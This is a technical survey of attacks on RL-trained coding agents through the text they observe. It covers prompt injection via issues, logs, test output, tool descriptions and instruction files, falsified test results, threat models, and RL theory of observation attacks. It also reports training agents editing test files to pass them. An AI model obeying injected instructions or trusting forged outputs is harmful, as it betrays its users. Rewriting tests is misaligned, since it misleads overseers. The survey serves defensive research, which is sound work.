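# Robustness of RL-trained coding agents to attacker-controlled observations

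## Coding agents, what they observe, and who can control it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks by searching a codebase, editing files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. Developers train many of the models these agents use by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The text that tests, compilers and programs return is nearly always truthful during this training, but in everyday use some of it can come from an attacker.

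Robustness to attacker-controlled observations is how well an agent keeps to its user's task, and completes it correctly, when an attacker controls some of what it observes. The worry is that RL rewards agents for acting on test results and error messages because these are reliable in training, and that agents will keep doing so when they are false or hostile. Alternatively, language models may already have this weakness before RL, and RL may only leave it in place.

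### One bug fix, step by step

An agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the software that connects them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in OpenAI's Codex works. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. If the model requests a tool call, such as listing a directory, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

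Suppose someone reports that a calendar library rejects 29 February in leap years. The report, which programmers call an issue, is the first thing in the agent's context. The agent searches the code for the function that checks dates, opens the file and runs the project's 42 tests. The output shows 41 passes and one failure, with the expected result next to the actual one. The agent changes the function to treat every fourth year as a leap year, then runs the tests again. A different test fails, because 1900 was not a leap year. The agent adds the exception for centuries, runs the tests a third time, gets "42 passed" and submits the change.

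In this example, the agent learned about the library only from text that the harness sent it, and it based its decision to stop on one short line of that text.

### The same task in the terms of RL

RL has standard terms for this loop. The *state* is the true condition of the environment, an *action* is what the agent does, an *observation* is what the environment returns, the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, and the *reward* is the score. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) applies these terms to an agent that fixes GitHub issues. The state *z* covers the whole file system, the source code and the running processes. An action *a* is a shell command, a search, an edit that replaces a range of lines, or a "submit" that ends the attempt. An observation *o* is usually the command's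 printed output and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded.

The agent never has access to *z*. Its policy, π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), assigns a probability to each possible action based on the history *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The reward is zero until the end, when it is 1 if the final change passes a set of validation tests and 0 otherwise. Training methods such as GRPO compare this reward across several attempts at the same task. RL researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

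An observation can reveal very little of the environment's state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent working in a company's systems, where the state may include millions of documents, service settings and logs, but the observation after an action may be a single success message. In the formal model, a function O(*o* | *z*′) gives the probability of each observation *o* once the environment has moved to the new state *z*′. In training, a working compiler or test runner serves as O, and its output is good evidence about the state. Researchers often take this for granted. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from feedback in words, counts execution traces and unit-test verdicts among "verified signals". They are verified only as long as nobody tampers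 with them, and once the agent is in use there is usually no reward that would reveal tampering.

### Who can write to each channel

An observation channel is any route by which text from outside the model enters the agent's context during a task. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, draw the line of trust strictly. In a session that a developer starts, they trust the developer's request, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer has configured) and the developer's private settings. They treat everything from the repository or from a command's output as untrusted, which covers nearly all that the agent read while it fixed the calendar. How easily an outsider can get text into a channel varies a good deal:

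- Repository files include source code, configuration, the README (a project's front-page documentation) and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which many harnesses load automatically. The maintainers write them, and so does anyone whose pull request, or proposed change, the maintainers accept. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) adds templates, insiders, compromised accounts and compromised dependencies as ways in. An attacker does not always need acceptance. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, studied agents that review pull requests automatically, and found that harnesses loaded an instruction file from the unaccepted pull request as if it came from the project's operators.
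- Issues, pull request descriptions and comments on a public project can come from anyone with a GitHub account. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, contrast them with READMEs. Maintainers write a README and visitors' agents read it, whereas strangers write issues and the maintainers' own agents read them, often while holding credentials for the project.
- Test output depends on the test runner, the test code and the fixtures (data and set-up files that tests load). Anybody who can change one of these can make the tests print what they like. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a tampered fixture, from a contributor or a compromised dependency, that prints an official-looking notice about a changed signing key.
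- Compiler errors often quote the source code, and a project's authors word the errors that their own program raises. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested this route with an error message that suggested installing an unrelated package. The agents treated the suggestion as suspicious, although the same models were less wary of instructions from a project's own list of required packages.
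- Logs are open to a program's ordinary users. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, points out that an application typically records the input that caused an error, so a user who triggers an error also writes to the log. The attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) has no credentials at all and only sends traffic to a public service.
- Service responses come from whoever runs the service, which may be another team, another company or an intruder.
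- CI messages come from continuous integration, the automated system that builds and tests each proposed change. The people who maintain a CI job control its messages, and code from a contributor can print into its output when the job runs.
- Package documentation comes from the package's author. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, notes that the author of a dependency's dependency is close enough. Security scanners and signatures guard the package's code, but no tool checks its documentation.
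- Tool descriptions tell the model what an external tool does and how to call it. The operator of the tool writes them. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026) the attacker runs a tool server and can word its tools' names, descriptions and argument formats, but cannot force anyone to install it. The operator also writes the tool returns, the text that the tool sends back after each call.

Attacks hidden in GitHub text were rare in 2026. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items, and four more in READMEs. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run CI jobs. The count does not include attacks in plain view, or attacks in test output,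 logs or service responses, where the rate could be quite different.

### Falsified returns and injected instructions

A falsified return gives the agent false information but contains no instruction. In the calendar example, the test command would print "42 passed" when two tests had failed, and the agent would submit a broken fix. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) build their tests this way in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let a tool run normally, then change only the part of its output that bears on the answer, such as the number a code executor returns. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the attacker gains more. A coding agent chooses software libraries by their record of successful runs, and the attacker steers it towards a malicious library without any written instruction, by feeding in false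 failures for secure libraries and false successes for the malicious one.

An injected instruction is text in an observation that tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. An attack that uses such text is called prompt injection. As a harmless example, suppose the user wants only a fix for February, but a line in a log contains an instruction to add a smiley to the README. The attack works if the agent adds the smiley. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the model receiving the developer's request and the contents of the workspace as one stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between them.

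Harnesses label messages by origin, but some lose the labels when they replace an overly long conversation with a summary. Dabirsiaghi found that five open-source harnesses flatten the conversation into plain text before summarizing it. In these harnesses, when a file contained a forged line from "the user", the line appeared in the summary as a real instruction in 87–100% of trials. This never happened in four harnesses that kept the label in a separate field. An agent's ability to tell its user from an attacker therefore depends partly on the code around the model, which RL on the model does not change.

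An agent can refuse an injected instruction because the user never asked for the action, even if it can't tell whether the rest of the text is true. To catch a falsified return, it needs other evidence, such as a second look at the code, a different way of running the test, or its own knowledge of what the answer should be. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse attacks through live components such as a backend service or a test harness, and they separate the authority to report from the authority to direct action. For example, a backend team may report that its service has failed, but it has no authority over files on another developer's machine. An agent that used this distinction as a defence would reject the injected instruction but still accept a falsified return, because the component is entitled to report the result that has been falsified.

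Real attacks can combine a plausible explanation for a failure with an action the attacker wants the agent to take. Fu and colleagues wrote messages that did this by presenting the action as the repair.

### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without one. Most studies of coding agents let the attacker write to one or more observation channels but not alter the model, the system prompt, the user's request or the harness. In Fu and colleagues' set-up, the attacker also cannot make the agent contact the compromised service and must wait until the task calls for it.

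Within those limits, a compromised service lets an attacker choose when to send text to the agent. The service can answer normally most of the time, send the attacker's text only after a particular request or failed check, and send it again when the agent retries, whereas a sentence in a README is the same whenever an agent opens the file. It also matters whether a person has to approve the agent's actions. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) assumes that the developer has already granted permissions, so the agent can use some tools without asking each time.

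Attackers' knowledge of their targets varies widely. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attacker knows only that some language model will read the logs. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, the attacker knows which class of security weakness the task is prone to. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, assume an attacker who runs a copy of the victim's agent, extracts its hidden instructions and tailors the attack to them. About one in five of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo found named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which means that the attacker had read the project's workflow first.

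Fu and colleagues sort attackers' aims into wasting the victim's computing resources, exposing information such as credentials, and changing the development environment, for example by installing a package. Other attackers want the agent to do its own job badly. The attacker in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* wants the agent to write code that works but is insecure, and the attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* wants a report that calls an intrusion harmless. A falsified return suits these aims well, because the agent only has to reach a wrong conclusion.

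Finally, an attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack uses text fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack uses text that the attacker has optimised against the particular model or defence under test. The framework of Isbarov and colleagues supports both, and for adaptive attacks it uses a language model to refine the text over repeated attempts. A live service that changes its replies during a task is not adaptive if the attacker wrote all the replies beforehand. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker optimises the text on a stand-in agent whose harness and model may differ from the victim's. The distinction matters most for judging defences. Fu and colleagues point to earlier evaluations in which defences that looked effective against static attacks failed against adaptive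 ones.

Unlike training-data poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns from, an attack on observations happens while the agent is working and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It also differs from reward hacking, in which the agent itself cheats on the tests, for instance by rewriting them so that they pass. In an attack on observations, someone else tampers with what the agent reads.

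## How training on execution feedback teaches reliance on it

When developers train a coding agent by RL, the model receives execution feedback (test results, error messages and other program output) during each rollout, or attempt at a task. Hidden tests that the model cannot run determine its grade after the rollout ends.

### The training loop

The tasks usually come from real software. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) built 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases. For each task, an AI agent removed a working feature, described the missing behaviour, and wrote tests by running the original code and recording what it did. The model being trained receives the description and the reduced codebase and has to restore the feature.

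Each rollout runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project where commands cannot damage anything outside it. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, a rollout involves tens or hundreds of tool calls and then receives a single score. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model inside three existing harnesses, and the average rollout in one of them took about 15 minutes. They ran eight rollouts per task, and Ye and colleagues ran 32.

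Ye and colleagues grade the code by adding hidden tests to the sandbox only after the model has finished. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Hiding the tests matters because models otherwise find shortcuts. Before adding their defences, Du and colleagues found agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others on the same task. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, give the usual formula for a group of *n* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ:

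*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the leap-year fix and only two handle the year 1900 correctly. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, this happened with about half the groups by the end.

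The last step is the update. For every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability at the time of the rollout. GRPO changes the weights to increase the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*)

A positive advantage makes a token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The clip limits how much one update can change the token's probability. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so a useful diagnosis and an unnecessary directory listing get the same credit if they occur in the same successful rollout.

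### Why the loss leaves observations out

The loss, the quantity that training minimises, covers only the text that the model wrote and not the text that the harness inserted. Developers call this masking, and there is a simple mathematical reason for it. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the model's action probabilities and the environment's responses. Taking logarithms gives

log *p*(rollout) = Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) + (terms for the environment)

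Only the first sum depends on the model's weights. Changing the weights doesn't change how a compiler responds to a given program, so the environment's terms contribute nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that without a mask, developers would be training a model to predict a search engine's output as if the model had chosen it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large gradient spikes when unmasked environments produce unexpected text. In a *Tool-Star* (2025) experiment, removing the mask made a small model's reward collapse to −1, although earlier work on single-tool training had found a different result.

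Masked text still affects what the model does next. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, keeps the returned rows in the model's context so that later turns can use them, and excludes them only from the ratio and the loss. In the formula above, observations are part of *h*ₜ, the history on which every action depends. In the leap-year example, training adjusts the probability of submitting after "42 passed" and of revising after "1 failed", but not the probability of those lines themselves.

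Training on execution feedback teaches the model what to do given a piece of output, but no term in the loss concerns whether the output was true. The model therefore learns to rely on the output, and it can learn scepticism only if scepticism leads to higher rewards.

Masking is also standard in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded transcripts, often before RL begins. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found that fine-tuning on actions alone made models worse at predicting terminal output. Training on the observations as well avoided this. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it also raised the success rate after GRPO from 5.6% to 7.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. A model that can predict what a command should print could compare a falsified output with its prediction, so masking observations might weaken a possible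 defence. This is conjecture, because the experiment measured prediction and task success, not resistance to false output.

### RLEF and the test with unrelated feedback

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) was an early demonstration that RL teaches models to use execution feedback. Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems, with up to three attempts at each. When an attempt failed, the model received the failed public tests, with the expected and actual output, or an error message. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all public and private tests and −1 if it did not, with a penalty of 0.2 for each response without valid code. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and compares a rollout's reward with a learned estimate of it instead of with the rewards of other rollouts.

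They compared three independent attempts with three successive attempts that included feedback. The percentages of test problems solved were:

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before RL | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, after RL | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, before RL | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70B, after RL | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before RL, feedback barely helped these models. They often repeated the same program even when the feedback showed the error. After RL, feedback improved the small model's score by 6.3 percentage points and the large one's by 9.8. RL also made the small model worse at solving problems without feedback. When Gehring and colleagues withheld the feedback during its training, the small model reached 10.9% instead of 16.0%, so most of the gain depended on having the feedback to learn from.

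They then ran an incorrect solution to a different problem and showed the trained models the result in place of feedback on their own code. The models repaired their programs much less often. The success rate of a single rollout fell, and the gap between real and unrelated feedback grew as the models got more turns. The chance that at least one of ten solutions was right fell only slightly, because the models kept producing varied programs and some happened to work.

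The test shows that the models had learned to use the content of the feedback. It is limited evidence about attacks, partly because the feedback was irrelevant and not designed to mislead. The harness also still ran the real public tests behind the scenes and ended the attempt when the program passed them, so the models never saw a false "passed", the falsified result that would do the most damage in the leap-year example.

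### Tool use under outcome rewards

In RLEF, the harness ran the tests after every attempt. In many later systems, the model decides when to run code, and RL makes it do so more often. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained mathematics models with access to a Python interpreter, and the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. In a similar experiment, *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the share reached nearly 98%. These figures don't measure how much the models rely on the results of running the code.

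In one of Li and colleagues' transcripts, the model's reasoning disagrees with its code's output. The problem concerns 12 numbered balls shared among three people. The model first reasons its way to the answer 2, 10 and 13, although no ball has the number 13. It then writes a program to check, the program prints 3, 10 and 12, and the model gives those numbers as its final answer. Li and colleagues present this as self-correction, and it is when the interpreter returns the program's real output. But a model that settles disagreements this way would also adopt a falsified output, after what looked like a careful check.

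Shang and colleagues' rStar2-Agent, another mathematics model with a Python tool, shows that an outcome reward does little to shape intermediate steps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Some rollouts reached the right answer after several failed tool calls, and GRPO reinforced the failed calls too. Among rewarded rollouts, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first and then levelled off at about 15% for one base model and 10% for another. Shang and colleagues call these errors "environment noise", but the error messages accurately described faults in code the model had written.

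Penalising errors directly is an obvious remedy, but Li and colleagues had tried it in ToRL and found no improvement. They suspected that a penalty encourages code too simple to fail. Shang and colleagues kept the outcome reward and changed which rollouts the model learned from. They sampled 32 per problem and kept 16, choosing the failures at random and favouring successes with tidy formatting and a low value of

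*p*ₑᵣᵣ = failed tool calls / all tool calls

Errors then continued to fall, and the answers became shorter and more accurate. This matters for observation attacks because an outcome reward does not change a habit that rarely affects the outcome. Wasted calls persisted under the reward until someone selected against them. A model could likewise finish training without learning to check what its tools report, and selecting for clean tool calls would not teach it to.

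### Turning diagnostics into reward

Some designs put execution feedback into the reward itself. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a method called RLCSF that scores every step by what the programming tools report. A language server is the program that underlines errors in a code editor. RLCSF combines three of its measurements into a potential, a number that indicates how good the workspace looks:

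Φ = −*w*_D *D* + *w*_S *S* + *w*_A *A*

*D* is the number of diagnostics, meaning reported errors and warnings. *S* measures whether a proposed edit is ready to apply safely, and *A* (which is unrelated to the advantage) measures confidence that the agent has found the right piece of code. The *w* terms are weights. The reward for a step is

*r*ₜ = γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁ − *w*_E *E*ₜ

where γ is a discount on the future and *E* is 1 if the tool call failed. In Zhang's example, a step removes three diagnostics, raises *S* by 1 and raises *A* by 0.24. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and no discount, it earns 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

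Zhang intends RLCSF to supplement the reward for finishing the task, not replace it, but it makes the dependence on the channel explicit. An agent earns reward directly for lowering the reported number of errors, and in training this nearly always means that the real number fell too. A second check that leaves the three measurements unchanged earns exactly zero when γ is 1. Without a discount or tool errors, the step rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so the total is the same whether or not the agent verified anything along the way.

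### Why checking goes unrewarded

If the training environment is honest, RL gives an agent little reason to learn to check what it observes:

1. The result is already true, so a competent check agrees with it.
2. The agent then does what it would have done anyway and submits the same change.
3. The hidden tests give the same reward to the rollout with the check and the rollout without it. On average, GRPO assigns the check no advantage.
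4. The check still uses up turns and tokens. Du and colleagues let a rollout that reaches its turn or token limit keep whatever score the unfinished work earns, so a check can turn a success into a failure if it uses the turns the agent needed. In ToRL's default setting the model had only one tool call per answer, which left none for a second opinion.

During training, an agent earns reward for acting promptly on execution output in every task where the output helps. Training therefore strengthens the agent's reliance on that output without reinforcing the habit of checking whether it can be trusted, which would help protect the agent from attacks.

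Good engineering makes this imbalance larger, because screening out faulty tasks and runs also removes many of the cases in which distrust would have been rewarded. The screening is still sensible, since a model can learn nonsense from a broken environment. Before training, Ye and colleagues run every task in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in both runs without the feature and pass in all four runs with it, which screens out tasks with unstable results. Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts because of timeouts and faulty set-ups. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains an agent to write tests, gives a rollout zero advantage if an operational error affects any of the runs that score it, so the rollout drops out of the update.

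The argument applies most directly to falsified returns, but a weaker version applies to injected instructions. Compilers and package managers often print suggestions, such as the command that installs a missing library. In an environment without attackers, an agent that follows these suggestions finishes more tasks than one that treats all output only as information. RL in such an environment could therefore reward some obedience to text in observations.

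### A worked example

The following numbers are this reference's own illustration and do not come from an experiment. An agent has written a patch that is correct with probability 0.7. It runs a test that reports whether the patch works, and then either submits the patch or revises it. Submitting a correct patch earns 1 and submitting a broken one earns −1. Revising costs 0.2 and always produces a correct patch, so it earns 0.8. (The 0.2 resembles a number in RLEF, but there it was a penalty for invalid code.)

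An agent that obeys an honest test submits the correct patches and revises the broken ones. It earns

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94

If an attacker inverts the result, the same agent revises the correct patches and submits the broken ones:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.26

The agent could also ignore the test, which makes the attacker irrelevant:

| Policy | Honest result | Inverted result |
|---|---|---|
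| Obey the test | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Always revise | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always submit | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Let *q* be the share of results that are inverted. An agent that obeys the results earns 0.94 − 0.68*q* on average, which is more than the 0.80 it would earn by ignoring them as long as *q* is below 0.14 / 0.68, or about 21%. Because *q* is near 0% in training, RL should produce an agent that obeys, but in deployment the attacker chooses *q*.

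Inverting every test result lowers the reward by 0.68. Of this, 0.54 comes from false passes, where the agent submits a broken patch because the test appeared to pass, and 0.14 comes from revising patches that were already correct.

Suppose the agent can also give up *c* of its reward to run a reliable check of whether the patch works. An agent that always checks earns 0.94 − *c*, so checking beats plain obedience only if *c* is less than 0.68*q*. At *q* = 0, any positive *c* makes checking worse than plain obedience. At *q* = 1%, *c* has to be less than 0.0068, about a thirtieth of the penalty for a revision.

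Even where checking a test result is worthwhile, the agent may seldom encounter a case that shows this. If 1% of results are inverted independently, an agent that always trusts them submits a broken patch in only 0.3% of rollouts. About 95% of groups of 16 rollouts would then contain no example in which trusting the test led to a bad score.

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the results an agent sees in training are almost always true. Some developers introduce faults on purpose, and some real test suites contain flaky tests, which pass or fail at random although the code has not changed. If flaky tests stay in the training set, RL can reward rerunning a test, because the outcome may change. But an agent trained this way might learn only to rerun the test, and an attacker who controls the test runner can print the same false result again.

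A true test result often doesn't tell the agent all it needs to know. The programming problems that Gehring and colleagues used for evaluation had a median of one public test, so a program could pass the public tests and fail the private ones. Ye and colleagues delete the project's original tests for the missing feature, leaving the agent to write its own. Rollouts in which it did so succeeded more often. RL can therefore teach an agent that "passed" is weak evidence of correct code. This is different from learning that "passed" may be forged, but some of the same habits help against both. An agent that runs its own test of the year 1900 could discover that the official test output was false, provided that the attacker does not also control the output of the agent's test.

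Checks may also take less extra work than the argument implies. In a run by Du and colleagues, the share of rollouts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1% during RL, and the average number of turns rose from 46.6 to 83.1. Nothing in that training pushed the agent to use fewer turns, at least while it stayed within its limits. The agent was mostly checking its own work, which is wrong often enough to make checking useful. Once it has the habit, noticing a false test result may take almost no extra work.

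Finally, the model may already be sceptical of tool output when RL begins. Its earlier training data included a great deal about bugs, scams and unreliable software, and its developer may have trained it to refuse instructions in tool output. If checking tool output doesn't lower the reward and the output is accurate, RL neither favours nor discourages checking, and the earlier scepticism could survive. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model, would help to preserve it. Gehring et al. used one, but Li et al., Feng et al. and Shang et al. did not. Shang et al. left it out so that the model could explore new ways of using tools.

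## Attacks on observations in reinforcement learning: the theory

RL researchers were studying attacks on observations years before language models became coding agents. They altered the pixels or sensor readings given to agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots. Their theory defines exactly how much reward an agent loses under such an attack, and it led to two defences that now have counterparts for language models. Much of the theory also applies to text, but the defences assume that the attacker can make only small changes, which are hard to define for text.

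### The first attacks

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. An observation consisted of the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. The attacker could change each pixel by at most a small amount ε, and chose the change with a formula from earlier work on image classifiers:

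change = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*)

*J* measures how far the network is from choosing the action it originally preferred, and the gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the direction to change each pixel to increase *J*. With changes of size ε = 0.001, the attack often cut an agent's score by half or more. Storing the image with the usual 256 brightness levels erases changes that small.

Another version of the attack changed only a few pixels, but by a lot. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. An attacker who couldn't inspect the victim could compute the changes on a different agent trained for the same game. This was less effective but still lowered the score considerably in most games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) independently found that small perturbations easily fooled agents playing Pong.

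These attacks altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reasoned that most frames don't matter. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. They measured how much the agent cared about its choice by the gap between its most and least likely actions,

*c*(*s*) = maxₐ π(*a* | *s*) − minₐ π(*a* | *s*)

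and attacked only when the gap exceeded a threshold. Across five games, with pixel changes below 0.007, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

They also steered agents towards a state of the attacker's choosing. A model predicted future frames, a planner searched for a sequence of actions that led to the target, and the attacker then altered each frame so that the agent took the next planned action. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in the other two, where enemies appeared at random and the model could not predict them.

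The victims were small networks without defences, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Timing still matters for coding agents, because an attacker who controls a compromised service can also choose when it returns false data.

### The state-adversarial MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the agent observes the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker and called the result a state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. It has six parts:

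(*S*, *A*, *B*, *R*, *p*, γ)

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s*′, and *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability of arriving there. The discount on future rewards, γ, is between 0 and 1. These five parts make up an ordinary MDP. The new part, *B*, assigns each state *s* a perturbation set *B*(*s*), the set of observations the adversary may show the agent in place of *s*.

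The adversary is a function ν that picks one member of this set, ν(*s*). The agent chooses its action from π(*a* | ν(*s*)), but the environment continues from the true state *s*. The value of a policy under attack, written Ṽ, is the discounted reward the agent can expect, and it satisfies

Ṽ(*s*) = Σₐ π(*a* | ν(*s*)) Σ*ₛ*′ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ Ṽ(*s*′)]

The adversary appears only inside π. In the leap-year example, a forged "42 passed" can change what the agent does next, but the hidden tests still grade the real library. The worst adversary, ν\*, makes Ṽ as low as possible within the perturbation sets.

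In a robust MDP, a different model with a similar name, the agent observes the true state and the adversary chooses the environment's transition probabilities from a set of possible ones. For a robot, this could mean a heavier leg or a more slippery floor. For a coding agent, it could mean a deployment machine with a different compiler version, where the same code behaves differently but the error messages are accurate. Training for robustness to such changes doesn't necessarily help against false messages.

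The SA-MDP also differs from the partially observable process usually used to model coding agents. In that process, observations may be incomplete or noisy, but they follow fixed probabilities that the agent can learn. In the SA-MDP, an adversary picks whichever observation is worst for the particular agent it faces.

### Finding the worst attack is an RL problem

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the search for the worst adversary is itself an ordinary MDP. The adversary's "action" in state *s* is the observation ŝ that it shows, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. From the adversary's side, the agent is just part of the environment, so the probability of reaching the next state is

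*p̂*(*s*′ | *s*, ŝ) = Σₐ π(*a* | ŝ) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

A large negative reward rules out observations outside *B*(*s*). Standard MDP results then guarantee that a deterministic worst-case adversary exists. When the states are few enough to list, a simple iterative calculation finds it.

The proof also means that any RL algorithm can train an attacker, which needs to run the victim many times but doesn't need access to its weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such attackers against simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Earlier attacks had made a four-legged robot called Ant stop moving, but the learned adversary made it run the wrong way, reducing Ant's average score from 5,687 to −872.

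### There may be no best policy

In an ordinary MDP, some policy without memory or randomness does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper uses a three-state example to show that this can fail under attack. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state. Moving gives a reward of 1 in state 1, staying gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other choices give no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always chooses correctly gets a total discounted reward of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other to the agent.

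| Policy | Value without attack, from states 1 / 2 / 3 | Value under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action for the observed state | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |

The policy that is perfect without an attacker is worthless with one, because the attacker can always make it choose the wrong action by showing it a false state. The attacker cannot affect the coin-toss policy, which ignores the observation. This policy does better than always staying if the agent starts in state 1, and worse if the agent starts in state 2 or 3.

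No memoryless policy (one that uses only the current observation) can have both advantages. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent has to stay no matter what it observes, even if it observes "state 1". But then it also stays when it really is in state 1, and earns nothing there.

For coding agents, the drop from 100 to 0 matters more than the lack of an optimal policy. Designers usually care about performance from the start of a task, and the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that is best from that point. It also leaves open whether an agent with memory could do better.

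### How much an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. If an agent behaves almost the same whichever permitted observation it receives, then an attacker can't cost it much. They measured the change in behaviour by the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities:

*D*(*s*, ŝ) = ½ Σₐ |π(*a* | *s*) − π(*a* | ŝ)|

This is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the agent would never take the same action after both observations. Let *V* be the policy's value without an attack. The bound is

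*V*(*s*) − Ṽ(*s*) ≤ α · max *D*

where the maximum covers all states and everything in their perturbation sets. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original constant α was wrong and corrected it to

α = 2 max|*R*| / (1 − γ)²

They also proved that the average of the worst *D* over the states the agent visits can replace the maximum.

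In the patch example from the previous section, the agent makes one decision after the test, so γ can be 0. The largest reward has size 1, which gives α = 2. An agent that follows the test result submits after "passed" and revises after "failed", so *D* = 1 and the bound on the loss is 2. Inverting the results reduces this agent's reward by 0.68 on average. If the patch is broken, the loss is 1.8, which is close to the bound.

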